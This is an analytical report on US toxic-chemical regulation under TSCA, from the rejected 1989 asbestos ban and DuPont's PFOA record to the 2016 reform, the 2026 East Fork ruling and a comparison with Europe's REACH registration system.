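### Why the court rejected the ban

The 1989 rule banned most asbestos products in three stages: flooring, roofing felt and clothing in 1990, most brakes in 1993, and the remaining brakes, pipes and shingles in 1996. EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 with discounting, and cost $450 million to $800 million.

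Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them unanimously in October 1991. It relied mainly on section 6, which required EPA, once it found an unreasonable risk, to protect against that risk "using the least burdensome requirements". The section listed the measures EPA could take, starting with a total ban, followed by limits on quantity or use, and then warning labels and disposal rules. The court read this list as a ranking from most to least burdensome. EPA had to start with the mildest measure, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only if the milder one would leave too much risk. To justify a ban, it had to show that no milder measure would be adequate.

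EPA had compared only two situations, one with no new regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacturing. The five versions of the ban it had studied differed only in their dates. It had dismissed labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save. EPA reasoned that no level of exposure was free of risk, but the judges answered that Congress had not told the agency to reduce risk to zero.

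The court also examined the ban product by product, and some of the results looked very bad for EPA:

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
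| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The rule as a whole was more cost-effective than these figures suggest. Its total cost averages roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths EPA expected to prevent and were fairly cheap to replace. But that average does little to justify the ban on shingles, which EPA could have left out of the rule.

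EPA had also counted lives saved only up to 2000, and then argued that the uncounted lives saved after that date justified the high prices. The court noted that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the calculation ended. It accepted that some benefits cannot be measured, but ruled that EPA could not create a large unmeasured benefit by choosing a short period.

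EPA had also changed its evidence too late. After the hearings closed, it filled gaps in its exposure data with figures from similar activities, which raised the estimated number of lives saved from 120 to 168. For gaskets, the estimate rose from about 7 to 32. EPA now assumed that more than 50,000 workers handled gaskets, up from an earlier estimate of 768. Manufacturers had no chance to question the new figures.

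### The argument about substitutes

The industry's most serious objection was that replacing asbestos could also kill people, mainly through the use of non-asbestos brakes. Nearly all new cars already had asbestos-free disk brakes, and a ban for new cars appeared reasonable to the judges. But older cars had brake systems designed around asbestos. A study that EPA had commissioned from a society of mechanical engineers found that safe replacements for many of these systems might not be available soon. An engineer who helped write the study testified that deaths from skidding would outnumber the lives saved by replacing asbestos. EPA had not estimated those deaths, and it expected another agency to regulate the new brakes.

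The objection to banning asbestos pipe was similar. PVC, the most likely replacement for asbestos cement, is made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. In a separate proceeding, EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 deaths a year. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives in 13 years.

EPA answered that it should not delay action on a serious, well-understood risk until it had measured the risk of every replacement. That is a sensible general policy, but the court had asked EPA only to weigh credible evidence of danger once someone had presented it, not to find and test every substitute. Rothschild thinks the judges were too quick to find the industry's evidence credible, since EPA's scientists had rejected the claims about cancer, and drivers in Europe were already using substitute brakes. Even so, EPA's case would have been much stronger if it had estimated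 the crash deaths itself.

The Fifth Circuit agreed that EPA could use TSCA against a hazard that spread across many industries and could treat all types of asbestos as similarly dangerous. It also upheld the bans on future uses and on products that had already left the US market before the rule. The court sent the rest of the rule back to EPA, which could have corrected its analysis and tried again.

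### Whether the law or the agency was at fault

EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that they would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban under section 6, and the agency did not attempt one before Congress changed the law in 2016. E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, later called the duty to rule out every milder measure "an impossible and impractical burden". EPA next banned a form of asbestos in 2024, in a rule that also went before the Fifth Circuit, according to ADAO (2026), an asbestos victims' group that took part in the case.

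Rothschild argues that EPA could have met the old standard. She redoes the estimate in the 1984 proposal, which had counted only deaths from two cancers and only among some workers. Including deaths from other diseases and among people living in cities brings the total to about 4,400. She values each life at $3.7 million, the middle of the range in EPA's own guidelines, and discounts at 3 percent. This puts the benefits at about $7.5 billion and the costs at $5.8 billion.

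This shows that EPA made its case look weaker than it was, but the calculation depends a good deal on the 1,750 deaths among city residents. Rothschild counts a ban as preventing all of them, although asbestos already in buildings would have kept releasing fibers. Her argument is also weaker for the rule EPA actually issued. The 202 lives in the 1989 estimate would be worth about $330 million by her method, less than the $450 million cost unless EPA also counted people it had left out.

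Some legal scholars have defended the decision as a useful check on a poorly argued rule. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, cited the ban as an example of spending great effort and money to save very few lives. Rothschild thinks the judges were right to fault EPA for not analyzing any alternative to a ban, but wrong to suggest that any adequate alternative, however obscure, would be enough to strike down a ban.

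The law and the agency both seem to deserve blame. EPA could have counted more deaths, compared three or four milder measures and dropped the least valuable bans. But asbestos had about 30 uses, and repeating that work for each use of each dangerous chemical would have been far beyond the agency's budget. EPA could perhaps have met the standard for asbestos, because studies of workers had already measured the danger. It would have had a much harder time with a chemical that had only a few animal studies.

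### What the makers of PFOA knew

DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M in 1951 and used it to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont called it C8, after its eight carbon atoms. PFOA was in use before TSCA, so it counted as an existing chemical.

PFOA's makers did study it. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that it enlarged the livers of rats, and in the late 1970s 3M found it in its workers' blood. In 1981 3M told DuPont about a study that seemed to show eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then tested pregnant employees and learned that PFOA had passed from a mother to her baby. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near the plant. It told neither EPA nor the plant's neighbors about these last two findings.

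Section 8(e) of TSCA was meant for situations like this. It required companies to report signs of a substantial risk immediately. The duty applied to existing chemicals and did not depend on a test rule, so it could have produced data very cheaply. But the company first decided whether its information was serious enough to report, and EPA could not easily challenge a decision about documents it had never seen.

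EPA received many of the documents in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained them while suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died. In 2004, EPA filed a complaint alleging that DuPont should have reported the transfer to the baby and the contamination of the water. DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting it had broken the law. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but it came to only about $500,000 for each year between 1981 and 2001.

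### What the C8 Science Panel found

Local residents also sued DuPont, and their settlement produced much better evidence about PFOA than TSCA had. DuPont paid for a health survey and for the C8 Science Panel, three independent epidemiologists acceptable to both sides. In 2005 and 2006, the survey collected medical histories from about 69,000 people who had used contaminated water for at least a year, and blood samples from nearly all of them. The median PFOA level in their blood was about 28 parts per billion, roughly seven times the US norm.

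A single blood sample is a poor measure of exposure 20 years earlier, and some diseases may change how fast the body removes PFOA. The researchers therefore estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions, models of air and groundwater, and where the person had lived. For their main cancer study, they followed about 32,000 adults, including plant workers, and checked reported cancers against medical records.

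In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It considered more than 50 diseases and found no such link for most of them, including birth defects, which had worried the companies in 1981.

A probable link meant that a connection was more likely than not, the usual standard in a civil lawsuit but a lower one than most scientists would want. The cancer results were fairly imprecise. When estimated exposure was 2.7 times as high, kidney cancer was about 10 percent more common and testicular cancer about 34 percent more common, but the margins of error included no effect. Researchers who examine 50 diseases will also find a few associations by chance.

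Smoking and diet are less likely to explain the study's findings, because people's exposure depended largely on which water district served them, which has little to do with either. Animal studies had also found tumors, including in the testes. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, relying mainly on animal studies and on evidence of how PFOA affects the body. It called the evidence from human cancer cases limited. PFOA probably caused some of the disease around the plant, but nobody can say with much confidence how many cases.

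### What earlier testing would have changed

More tests of asbestos would have changed almost nothing, since EPA had better evidence about it than about nearly any other chemical. Tests of its substitutes might have helped, because the court objected to the bans on brakes and pipes partly over what EPA did not know about the replacements. Many of these were also existing chemicals or contained them. But EPA would still have lost on the requirement to choose the least burdensome regulation.

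A test rule for PFOA around 1980 would probably have duplicated work that the companies did anyway. 3M ran a two-year rat study in the 1980s and found testicular tumors. A rule would have helped mainly by getting the results to EPA and, unless they were confidential, to the public. Ordinary toxicity tests would not have shown that PFOA was in the tap water, which was what residents most needed to know.

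EPA probably would not have banned PFOA even with this information. In the early 1980s it was unwilling to regulate asbestos, even though the evidence against asbestos was far stronger. But other people could have acted without having to prove an unreasonable risk. Once the documents became public, residents sued, and DuPont paid for carbon filters in local water systems. The filters began operating in 2007, and within a year the average PFOA level in residents' blood fell by about a quarter. DuPont had known about the contaminated water since 1984, so earlier disclosure could have spared residents up to 23 years of drinking it.

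## Did the 2016 reform close the gap?

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. For the first time, EPA had to review existing chemicals. It also got a quicker way to order tests and a more workable standard for restricting a chemical. But the reform has closed very little of the gap so far. Almost ten years after it passed, Bergeson and Engler counted final evaluations of 15 existing chemicals and final restrictions on five, and opponents had challenged all five restrictions in court.

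Chemical companies supported the reform partly because states had begun to write their own rules. California had required warnings on products containing certain toxic chemicals since 1986, and in 2008 both California and Washington State passed broader laws. Bergeson and Engler, whose firm advises chemical companies, think this patchwork of state laws was probably the main reason the industry decided it needed a stronger national law.

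### How the new system works

EPA first had to find out which chemicals on the Inventory companies still used. Companies reported what they had made, imported or processed in the ten years before the act, and EPA labeled those substances active and the rest inactive. Roughly 42,000 of about 86,000 substances are now active. EPA had once estimated that 15,000 were in commerce, but the figures are not quite comparable, since a single batch in ten years was enough to make a substance active. A company that wants to bring back an inactive substance must notify EPA, but the notice does not lead to a safety review.

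EPA then decides which chemicals to examine first, a step that takes nine months to a year. It gives high priority to any chemical that may present an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. Each high-priority chemical then gets a full risk evaluation covering its "conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, process, use and dispose of it, or foreseeably might. EPA has three years to finish the evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and may not consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

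If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical. It has two years to issue a final rule, and extensions to the evaluation and the rule can together add up to two years. Even on schedule, EPA can take six to eight years from when it starts considering a chemical to when it issues a rule, and companies then usually get more time to comply.

Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" wording that the Fifth Circuit had relied on in 1991. EPA still has to consider a rule's costs and, if it wants to ban a chemical, the available substitutes. But it no longer has to prove that every milder measure would fail.

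The act also set a minimum pace. EPA had to have 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019 and must start another each time it finishes one. Companies pay fees, which Congress meant to cover up to about a quarter of the cost of this work.

### What test orders changed

EPA can now send a test order directly to the companies that make a chemical, without writing a rule. It no longer has to show first that the chemical may be dangerous or that many people come into contact with it, which largely removes the Catch-22 that Denison described. Bergeson and Engler list the remaining conditions: EPA must have a basis for the request, the information must not already be reasonably available, and a suitable test method must exist. For a chemical under evaluation, needing the result to complete that work is enough.

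But the orders help only with chemicals that EPA has already picked out. Congress let EPA order tests to decide a chemical's priority, but did not let it use that power to require a minimum set of data for all existing chemicals. A chemical that nobody has studied may stay unstudied, because EPA has no particular reason to notice it.

EPA was also slow to use the orders. In January 2021, more than four years after the reform, it announced orders for nine chemicals under evaluation, and in March 2022 it ordered further tests of eight of them. It planned 24 orders for PFAS, the family of forever chemicals that includes PFOA, and had issued three by the end of 2023. Together these orders covered 12 chemicals, compared with the 34 that EPA's old test rules covered between 2009 and 2013. The comparison is a little unfair, because the old rules mostly required basic screening data, while many of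 the new orders were meant to fill specific gaps in a detailed evaluation. Still, it suggests that slow rulemaking was not the only reason for so few tests.

Companies challenged several of the orders, arguing that existing data were sufficient or that EPA could not require tests from firms that no longer made the chemical. A company has only 60 days after an order to go to court, but EPA can take many months to decide whether the company's existing data are sufficient, so companies sue as a precaution. Bergeson and Engler write that the industry largely won the PFAS cases because EPA acted hastily and was not prepared to run a testing program. In one case, EPA agreed to treat an order as satisfied and not to ask for more tests.

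### How far behind EPA is

EPA chose the first ten chemicals for evaluation in December 2016. Most were solvents, such as methylene chloride and trichloroethylene, and the list also included asbestos. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), EPA settled the scope of all ten evaluations on time but met only one of the later deadlines.

EPA chose the next 20 chemicals in December 2019, so their evaluations were due by mid-2023 even with the extension. In October 2026 it was still publishing drafts for two of them, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*. These two evaluations are more than three years late, and EPA must finish them before it can begin to restrict the solvents.

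EPA told GAO that the main cause of the delays was a lack of resources, including staff. GAO thought poor planning had also contributed. EPA had assessed in March 2021 which skills it lacked, but that assessment was out of date, and the agency had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the people it needed. It wrote an action plan in February 2024, then paused it after reorganizing the chemicals office in October 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed the problem as only partly addressed.

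The reform also slowed EPA's reviews of new chemicals. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022, the agency typically finished fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days. Bergeson and Engler put the average review at about 500 days and EPA's output at 185 decisions a year, roughly a quarter of the rate before 2016. EPA now restricts 85 percent of new chemicals in some way, up from about 24 percent.

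Some of this delay probably reflects an improvement, because EPA must now reach a formal decision on every new chemical. But the delay also strengthens the bias toward old products that Huber complained about. A company with a safer substitute for an existing solvent may wait well over a year and then face restrictions, while the old solvent stays on sale.

### How long a full review would take

If EPA always has 20 evaluations under way and each takes three and a half years, it finishes about 5.7 a year. At that pace, evaluating all 42,000 active chemicals would take 7,350 years. EPA has actually finished 15 evaluations in roughly nine and a half years, or about 1.6 a year, and at that pace the work would take more than 26,000 years.

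These numbers greatly overstate the problem, because most chemicals do not need a full evaluation. The law expects EPA to set aside low-priority chemicals after a much shorter review. Companies make many of the others only in small amounts, and EPA can evaluate some close relatives together, as it did with five phthalates, which soften plastic. The estimate depends mostly on how many chemicals are left after screening:

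| Chemicals that need a full evaluation | Years at 20 every 3.5 years | Years at EPA's actual pace |
|---|---|---|
| All 42,000 active chemicals | 7,350 | 26,600 |
| The 2,800 in the HPV Challenge | 490 | 1,770 |
| One in ten of those 2,800 | 49 | 177 |
| The 90 on a priority list EPA drew up in 2014 | 16 | 57 |

The one-in-ten figure is only a guess, but it illustrates how good screening can cut a backlog from thousands of years to decades. EPA could finish its own priority list in 16 years at the minimum pace, but at the actual pace even that list would take until the second half of this century.

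Screening is also a large but manageable job. At the 100 hours or so that EPA staff used to spend on each review, 42,000 chemicals would take 4.2 million hours, or about 23 years for a team of 100 people. Better software could presumably shorten that. The harder problem is that these reviews relied on existing data, and the earlier surveys found that many chemicals lacked it. To screen those chemicals, EPA has to rely on computer predictions or order tests. So the reform's main weakness may be the lack of a general duty to supply basic data, rather than the slow pace of full evaluations.

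### Why EPA kept changing its method

Some of the delay came from changes of administration. The Lautenberg Act did not define "unreasonable risk", and three administrations have disagreed about how to assess it. In 2017, under President Trump, EPA adopted a procedure that judged each condition of use separately. In 2021, under President Biden, EPA decided to make a single finding for the whole chemical, count more routes of exposure, and stop assuming that workplace safety rules protected workers. It reopened all ten finished evaluations to apply these changes and put the new approach into a rule in 2024. In September 2025, under Trump again, EPA proposed to return to something close to the 2017 procedure.

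Both methods have advantages. People may be exposed to a chemical through several uses at once, and evaluating each use separately can miss the total exposure. But companies object that a finding against the whole chemical also harms the uses that EPA considers safe, because it alarms customers and neighbors and invites lawsuits. Some producers may stop selling the chemical altogether.

The disagreement about workers probably affects the results more. If EPA assumes that workers wear suitable gloves and respirators, it will find unreasonable risk in fewer uses. The Biden administration thought that workers might not always receive equipment that fits and works, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Paused Chemical Lawsuits Offer Path to Regulatory Overhaul* (2026). The EHA case involved a similar dispute over gloves.

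The courts could not settle these questions quickly. Opponents can challenge a finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk as soon as EPA issues it. But they can challenge a finding of unreasonable risk only after EPA has written the final rule, which usually takes years. If a court then rejects the finding, EPA has to redo both the finding and the rule, as happened with methylene chloride.

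### What the Fifth Circuit decided in *East Fork*

Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint removers, metal cleaning and chemical manufacturing, and its fumes can kill people in enclosed spaces. It was the first chemical to get a final evaluation under the Lautenberg Act, in June 2020. EPA examined 53 conditions of use and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them. In November 2022, partly in response to a lawsuit, EPA replaced this with a finding that the chemical as a whole poses an unreasonable risk. NRDC's *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)* describes the lawsuit, which environmental groups and a union brought.

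The final rule, in May 2024, banned 40 of the uses and allowed the other 13 only under strict controls. It limited workers' average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, while OSHA's limit was 25. EPA's limit for 15-minute exposures was 16 parts per million, while OSHA's comparable limit was 125.

Two companies and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, challenged the rule as too strict, and the Sierra Club challenged it as too weak. By the time the Fifth Circuit heard the case, the administration had changed, and EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

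On September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court unanimously canceled both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, and sent them back to the agency. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes three main holdings:

1. EPA must judge the risk of each condition of use and may not rely on one finding for the whole chemical.
2. EPA may restrict a use only to the extent necessary to remove the unreasonable risk. It had not shown that all its bans and very low exposure limits were necessary.
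3. EPA did not have enough evidence to assume that workers go without protective equipment. The assumption also conflicted with OSHA's standards and EPA's own past practice.

The court also held EPA to TSCA's "substantial evidence" standard. As Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision*, this standard is stricter than the usual test for federal rules, and EPA needs a strong justification before it discounts information companies have submitted. The judges did not find methylene chloride safe, and they rejected the Sierra Club's request for tighter restrictions.

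*East Fork* brings back part of the burden that Congress tried to remove in 2016. EPA now has to support each restriction with evidence about a particular use, which could mean 53 separate arguments for a chemical with 53 uses. This is demanding but probably not impossible, since EPA's 2020 evaluation judged the uses one by one and found an unreasonable risk in 47. A new rule could therefore cover most of the same uses, if EPA chooses to write one.

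*East Fork* does not bind courts elsewhere in the country. In a pending Third Circuit case about trichloroethylene, a group of states argues in a brief that EPA was right to regulate the risk of the chemical as a whole (California Attorney General, 2026). Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear law means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. Different appeals courts could now read TSCA in different ways, and EPA could not resolve the conflict by changing its own policy.

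The Fifth Circuit had already stopped EPA from avoiding this process by treating an old use as new. Inhance treats plastic containers with fluorine, which creates PFAS as a byproduct. EPA tried to stop the fluorination under its rules for significant new uses, which let the agency act without the cost analysis that section 6 requires. The court held in 2024 that Inhance's forty-year-old process "is not 'new' in any pertinent sense of the word", according to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. So even after the reform, how much EPA has to prove can depend on when a use began.

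### Where the rules of 2024 stand

In 2024 EPA issued five rules that followed full evaluations. One is securely in force, the Fifth Circuit has canceled another, and EPA is revising or considering changes to the other three.

| Chemical | What the rule required | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile asbestos | Ban on the remaining uses | In force; the Fifth Circuit dismissed all challenges in November 2026 |
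| Methylene chloride | Ban on 40 uses, controls on 13 | Canceled in September 2026 |
| Trichloroethylene | Ban on all uses, some after several years | EPA has postponed parts and plans to revise it; a lawsuit continues |
| Perchloroethylene | Ban on all consumer and many commercial uses | EPA is revising it; the lawsuit was on hold in March 2026 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Workplace controls for most continuing uses | EPA is considering changes; the lawsuit was on hold in March 2026 |

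On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit left EPA's asbestos ban in place without deciding whether EPA had justified it (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Industry groups had argued that the ban went too far, while unions and health groups had argued that it did not go far enough. The court dismissed the case because none of them had standing, the legal right to bring a case, which generally requires proof that the rule has injured them. The ban does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that it is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, 35 years after the same court rejected the previous one.

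The trichloroethylene rule let some companies keep using the solvent for several years if they protected their workers. EPA has repeatedly postponed provisions tied to these exemptions, most recently in May 2026, according to AIHA's *Another Postponement for TCE Requirements* (2026). Two large union organizations dropped their own lawsuit over the rule in March to focus on EPA's planned revision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA’s Revision* (2026). EPA is also revising its rule on perchloroethylene, which is used in dry cleaning and metal degreasing, including the workplace limit of 0.14 parts per million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025).

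EPA has also regulated decaBDE, a flame retardant, under a separate part of the act that lets it restrict certain long-lasting chemicals without a full evaluation. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent that rule back because EPA had not properly addressed exposure through waste and sewage sludge. The rule stays in force in the meantime, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. This process is probably quicker than a full evaluation, but it applies to only a small group of chemicals.

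### What Congress might change

In 2026 EPA needed Congress to renew its authority to collect fees, which was due to expire on September 30. Bergeson and Engler saw the deadline as a chance to amend the rest of the act. They wanted Congress to define terms such as "reasonably foreseen", so that EPA would not have to consider every conceivable use, and to let companies challenge a finding of unreasonable risk immediately. An early challenge could have exposed the problems with the methylene chloride finding before EPA spent more than a year writing a rule based on it. But allowing early challenges would also give opponents two chances to sue over each chemical, which might well slow the process.

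Republicans on the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee proposed an overhaul of TSCA in March 2026. In August, Project TENDR, a group of more than 30 scientists, doctors and health advocates, urged the committee not to weaken the act. The group wrote that scientists and health experts were being sidelined in the debate and that the changes would put children at risk, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Jonathan Kalmuss-Katz, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Bloomberg Government that even the 2024 rules offered only the minimum protection the law allows, and that weakening them would be illegal. Trade associations generally consider those rules far too restrictive.

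The November 2026 elections made a Republican overhaul much less likely, because Democrats won control of the House and the Senate from January 2027. By November 12, six weeks after the deadline, Congress had still not renewed the fees. Aidala (2026) wrote that day, in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, that the outgoing Congress could still do so but would probably not make larger changes to TSCA. Democrats could try to strengthen the act in 2027, but President Trump could veto their bill. EPA can keep revising the 2024 rules without a new law. In July it gave companies more time to meet worker-protection requirements for two chemicals, as Borst (2026) reported in *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*.

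## How did Europe and Canada get data on chemicals already in use?

US regulators still have to single out an existing chemical before its makers have to provide any test data. The European Union once had a similar system, which worked about as badly. In 2006 the EU replaced it with REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which requires companies to file safety data on a chemical or stop selling it. Canada tried a cheaper approach, in which government scientists sorted about 23,000 chemicals in seven years, mostly with existing data and computer models, and then looked more closely at fewer than a fifth of them.

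### Why Europe's first system failed

The EU required companies to test a new chemical before selling more than 10 kilograms of it, but exempted the 100,106 substances reported as already on the market in September 1981. Twenty years later, according to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), there were about 2,700 new substances, and the existing ones still made up more than 99 percent of the volume sold.

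The EU tried to correct this in 1993 with the Existing Substances Regulation. IEEP's *Historical legislation testing existing chemicals* (2022) explains that manufacturers and importers had to submit the data they already had, which the Commission used to list chemicals for closer study. National authorities then assessed the risks of those chemicals. They could demand new tests only through a slow committee procedure, and only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk. The Commission admitted that without test results it was "almost impossible to provide such proof". Denison described essentially the same Catch-22 in TSCA.

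The authorities also had trouble finding out how people used the chemicals, because the regulation required nothing from the companies that bought them. By 2006 they had started work on 141 of about 2,700 high-volume chemicals and finished only a fraction of those, according to Concawe (2006), a European oil industry research group.

Meanwhile, companies were introducing fewer new chemicals in Europe than in the United States, where they usually did not have to test first. The Commission thought the burden on new chemicals was holding back safer products, which was also Huber's complaint about American law. The Commission proposed raising the 10-kilogram threshold to one tonne and applying the same rules to old and new chemicals. REACH therefore narrowed the gap between old and new chemicals partly by reducing the requirements for new ones.

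The Commission's best evidence for testing existing chemicals was that about 70 percent of the new substances companies had tested turned out to be dangerous in some way. The EU's legal category of dangerous substances ranged from skin irritants to carcinogens, and the figure for existing chemicals could be different. But it would be surprising if existing chemicals, which nobody had screened, were much safer.

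### How REACH brought in existing chemicals

Article 5 of the regulation, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making a substance in the EU or selling it there unless they have registered it (REACH Online, *Article 5*). A manufacturer or importer generally has to register a substance once it makes or imports at least one tonne of it a year. Regulators do not have to show that the substance might be dangerous or that anyone is exposed to it.

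Enforcing this immediately would have emptied the market, so existing chemicals went through three steps:

1. Companies pre-registered. Between June 1 and December 1, 2008, the window given in IEEP's *Registration Evaluation Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals* (2022), they told the new European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) which existing substances they made or imported. In return they could keep selling until a later deadline. A company that first reached one tonne after the window closed could still pre-register, according to HSENI, the safety regulator in Northern Ireland.
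2. Companies with the same substance joined an exchange forum. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour's *What applies after 31.5.2018* describes how they pooled their data, submitted a joint file and split the registration fee.
3. Companies registered by a deadline that depended on how much they sold and how hazardous the chemical was.

| Deadline | Existing chemicals due |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more a year; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life; 1 tonne or more if known to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm |
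| May 31, 2013 | 100 tonnes or more a year |
| May 31, 2018 | 1 tonne or more a year |

The joint file dealt with the kind of cost-sharing dispute that had troubled the HPV Challenge in the United States. Under REACH, importers and European manufacturers must both register, so neither can wait for the other to pay.

The amount of data also depends on tonnage. The Commission's 2001 plan called for mostly non-animal laboratory tests at 1 to 10 tonnes, a basic set of toxicity tests from 10 tonnes, and studies of long-term effects from 100 tonnes, with further studies from 1,000 tonnes. It estimated that the basic set would cost about €85,000 per substance and the two higher levels about €250,000 and €325,000. Spread over ten years of sales, the cost of the basic set adds €425 to the price of each tonne of a chemical sold at 20 tonnes a year. The cost of all three levels together adds only €66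 a tonne at 1,000 tonnes a year. A single rule strict enough for chemicals sold in large amounts would therefore have been too expensive for those sold in small amounts.

The Commission expected companies to test about 30,000 existing substances at a total cost of €2.1 billion over 11 years, excluding registration fees. The average of €70,000 per substance was less than the price of the basic set because about two-thirds of the substances were sold in amounts below 10 tonnes. The annual cost would have been around 0.05 percent of the value of the EU chemical industry's output in 1998. The Commission could not reliably estimate the value of the benefits, but a small reduction in chronic disease would probably have justified the cost.

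### What companies registered

When the last deadline passed in 2018, ECHA held nearly 90,000 registrations from 13,620 companies, covering 21,551 substances, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation. About half of these substances were in the group due in 2018. Companies submitted 33,363 registration files on 10,708 substances in that group, according to Schober's *ECHA Releases REACH Registration Data*. This suggests that if the EU had stopped after the second deadline, it would still have lacked data on the chemicals made or imported in smaller amounts.

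The total was well below the 30,000 the Commission had expected. Some companies may have dropped products that did not earn enough to pay for a registration, or cut production below a tonne, but the estimate could also have been too high. The total also leaves out polymers, which include most plastics. A recital in the regulation, also on REACH Online, exempts them until regulators find a practical way to pick out the risky ones.

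Registration did not always produce new tests. A company could instead submit an old study, a computer prediction, or results from a similar chemical (a method toxicologists call read-across), or argue that a test was unnecessary. These options save money and reduce animal testing, but each depends on a scientific argument that somebody has to check.

### How good the data are

Scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) have done the most systematic check. They began in 2014 with files for existing chemicals sold at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. The German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2015) presents their screening of 1,932 files. They compared the entries for a set of properties, such as reproductive toxicity and persistence in the environment, with what REACH requires. In 42 percent of the files, at least one entry was too complex for them to judge, according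 to the full report in BMUV's *REACH Compliance*. Most of these entries relied on read-across or gave reasons for omitting a test.

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) then examined these substitutes and omissions more closely. By the time of a 2018 workshop, BfR had found that companies departed from the standard tests for about 70 percent of the entries it assessed. On average across the endpoints, 31 percent of files for the chemicals Europeans use most met the requirements, 32 percent did not, and the rest remained unclear. These figures were interim, but they covered the chemicals for which REACH requires the most data.

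A third study examined eight endpoints and estimates of environmental exposure for chemicals sold at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. According to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020), 24 percent of entries broke the rules, ranging from 9 to 46 percent depending on the endpoint. Another 31 percent were too complex to judge, so 24 percent is a minimum.

ECHA's own checks seem to give much worse results. By the end of 2013 it had checked more than 1,000 files submitted for the first deadline and found 69 percent deficient, according to the abstracts in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 cases, or 74 percent.

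The two sets of results differ partly because ECHA mostly picks files that it suspects have gaps, so its failure rate does not apply to all registrations. ECHA also counts a whole file as deficient if one entry fails, so a file can easily fail while most of its data are acceptable. If each of eight entries had an independent 24 percent chance of failing, about 89 percent of files would have at least one gap (1 − 0.76⁸). Gaps probably cluster in the files of careless companies, so the true share is likely to be lower.

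Many of these files get through REACH registration because ECHA checks only that they are complete. Its staff and software confirm that the company has filled in each required part, but they don't judge whether a study is sound or an excuse is valid. A company therefore can't sell a chemical without a file, but it can keep selling one with a poor file until ECHA finds the problem and the company fixes it. This moves some of the work back to the regulator, though ECHA only has to point to a missing piece of data, which is much less than EPA had to show before 2016.

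### What the latest checks found

At first the law required ECHA to check only 5 percent of registrations. The EU raised this to 20 percent in 2019, and ECHA passed that target in 2023. In 2024 ECHA made 313 checks, which covered almost 2,000 registrations because companies share files, and sent 208 decisions asking for more data, according to JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*.

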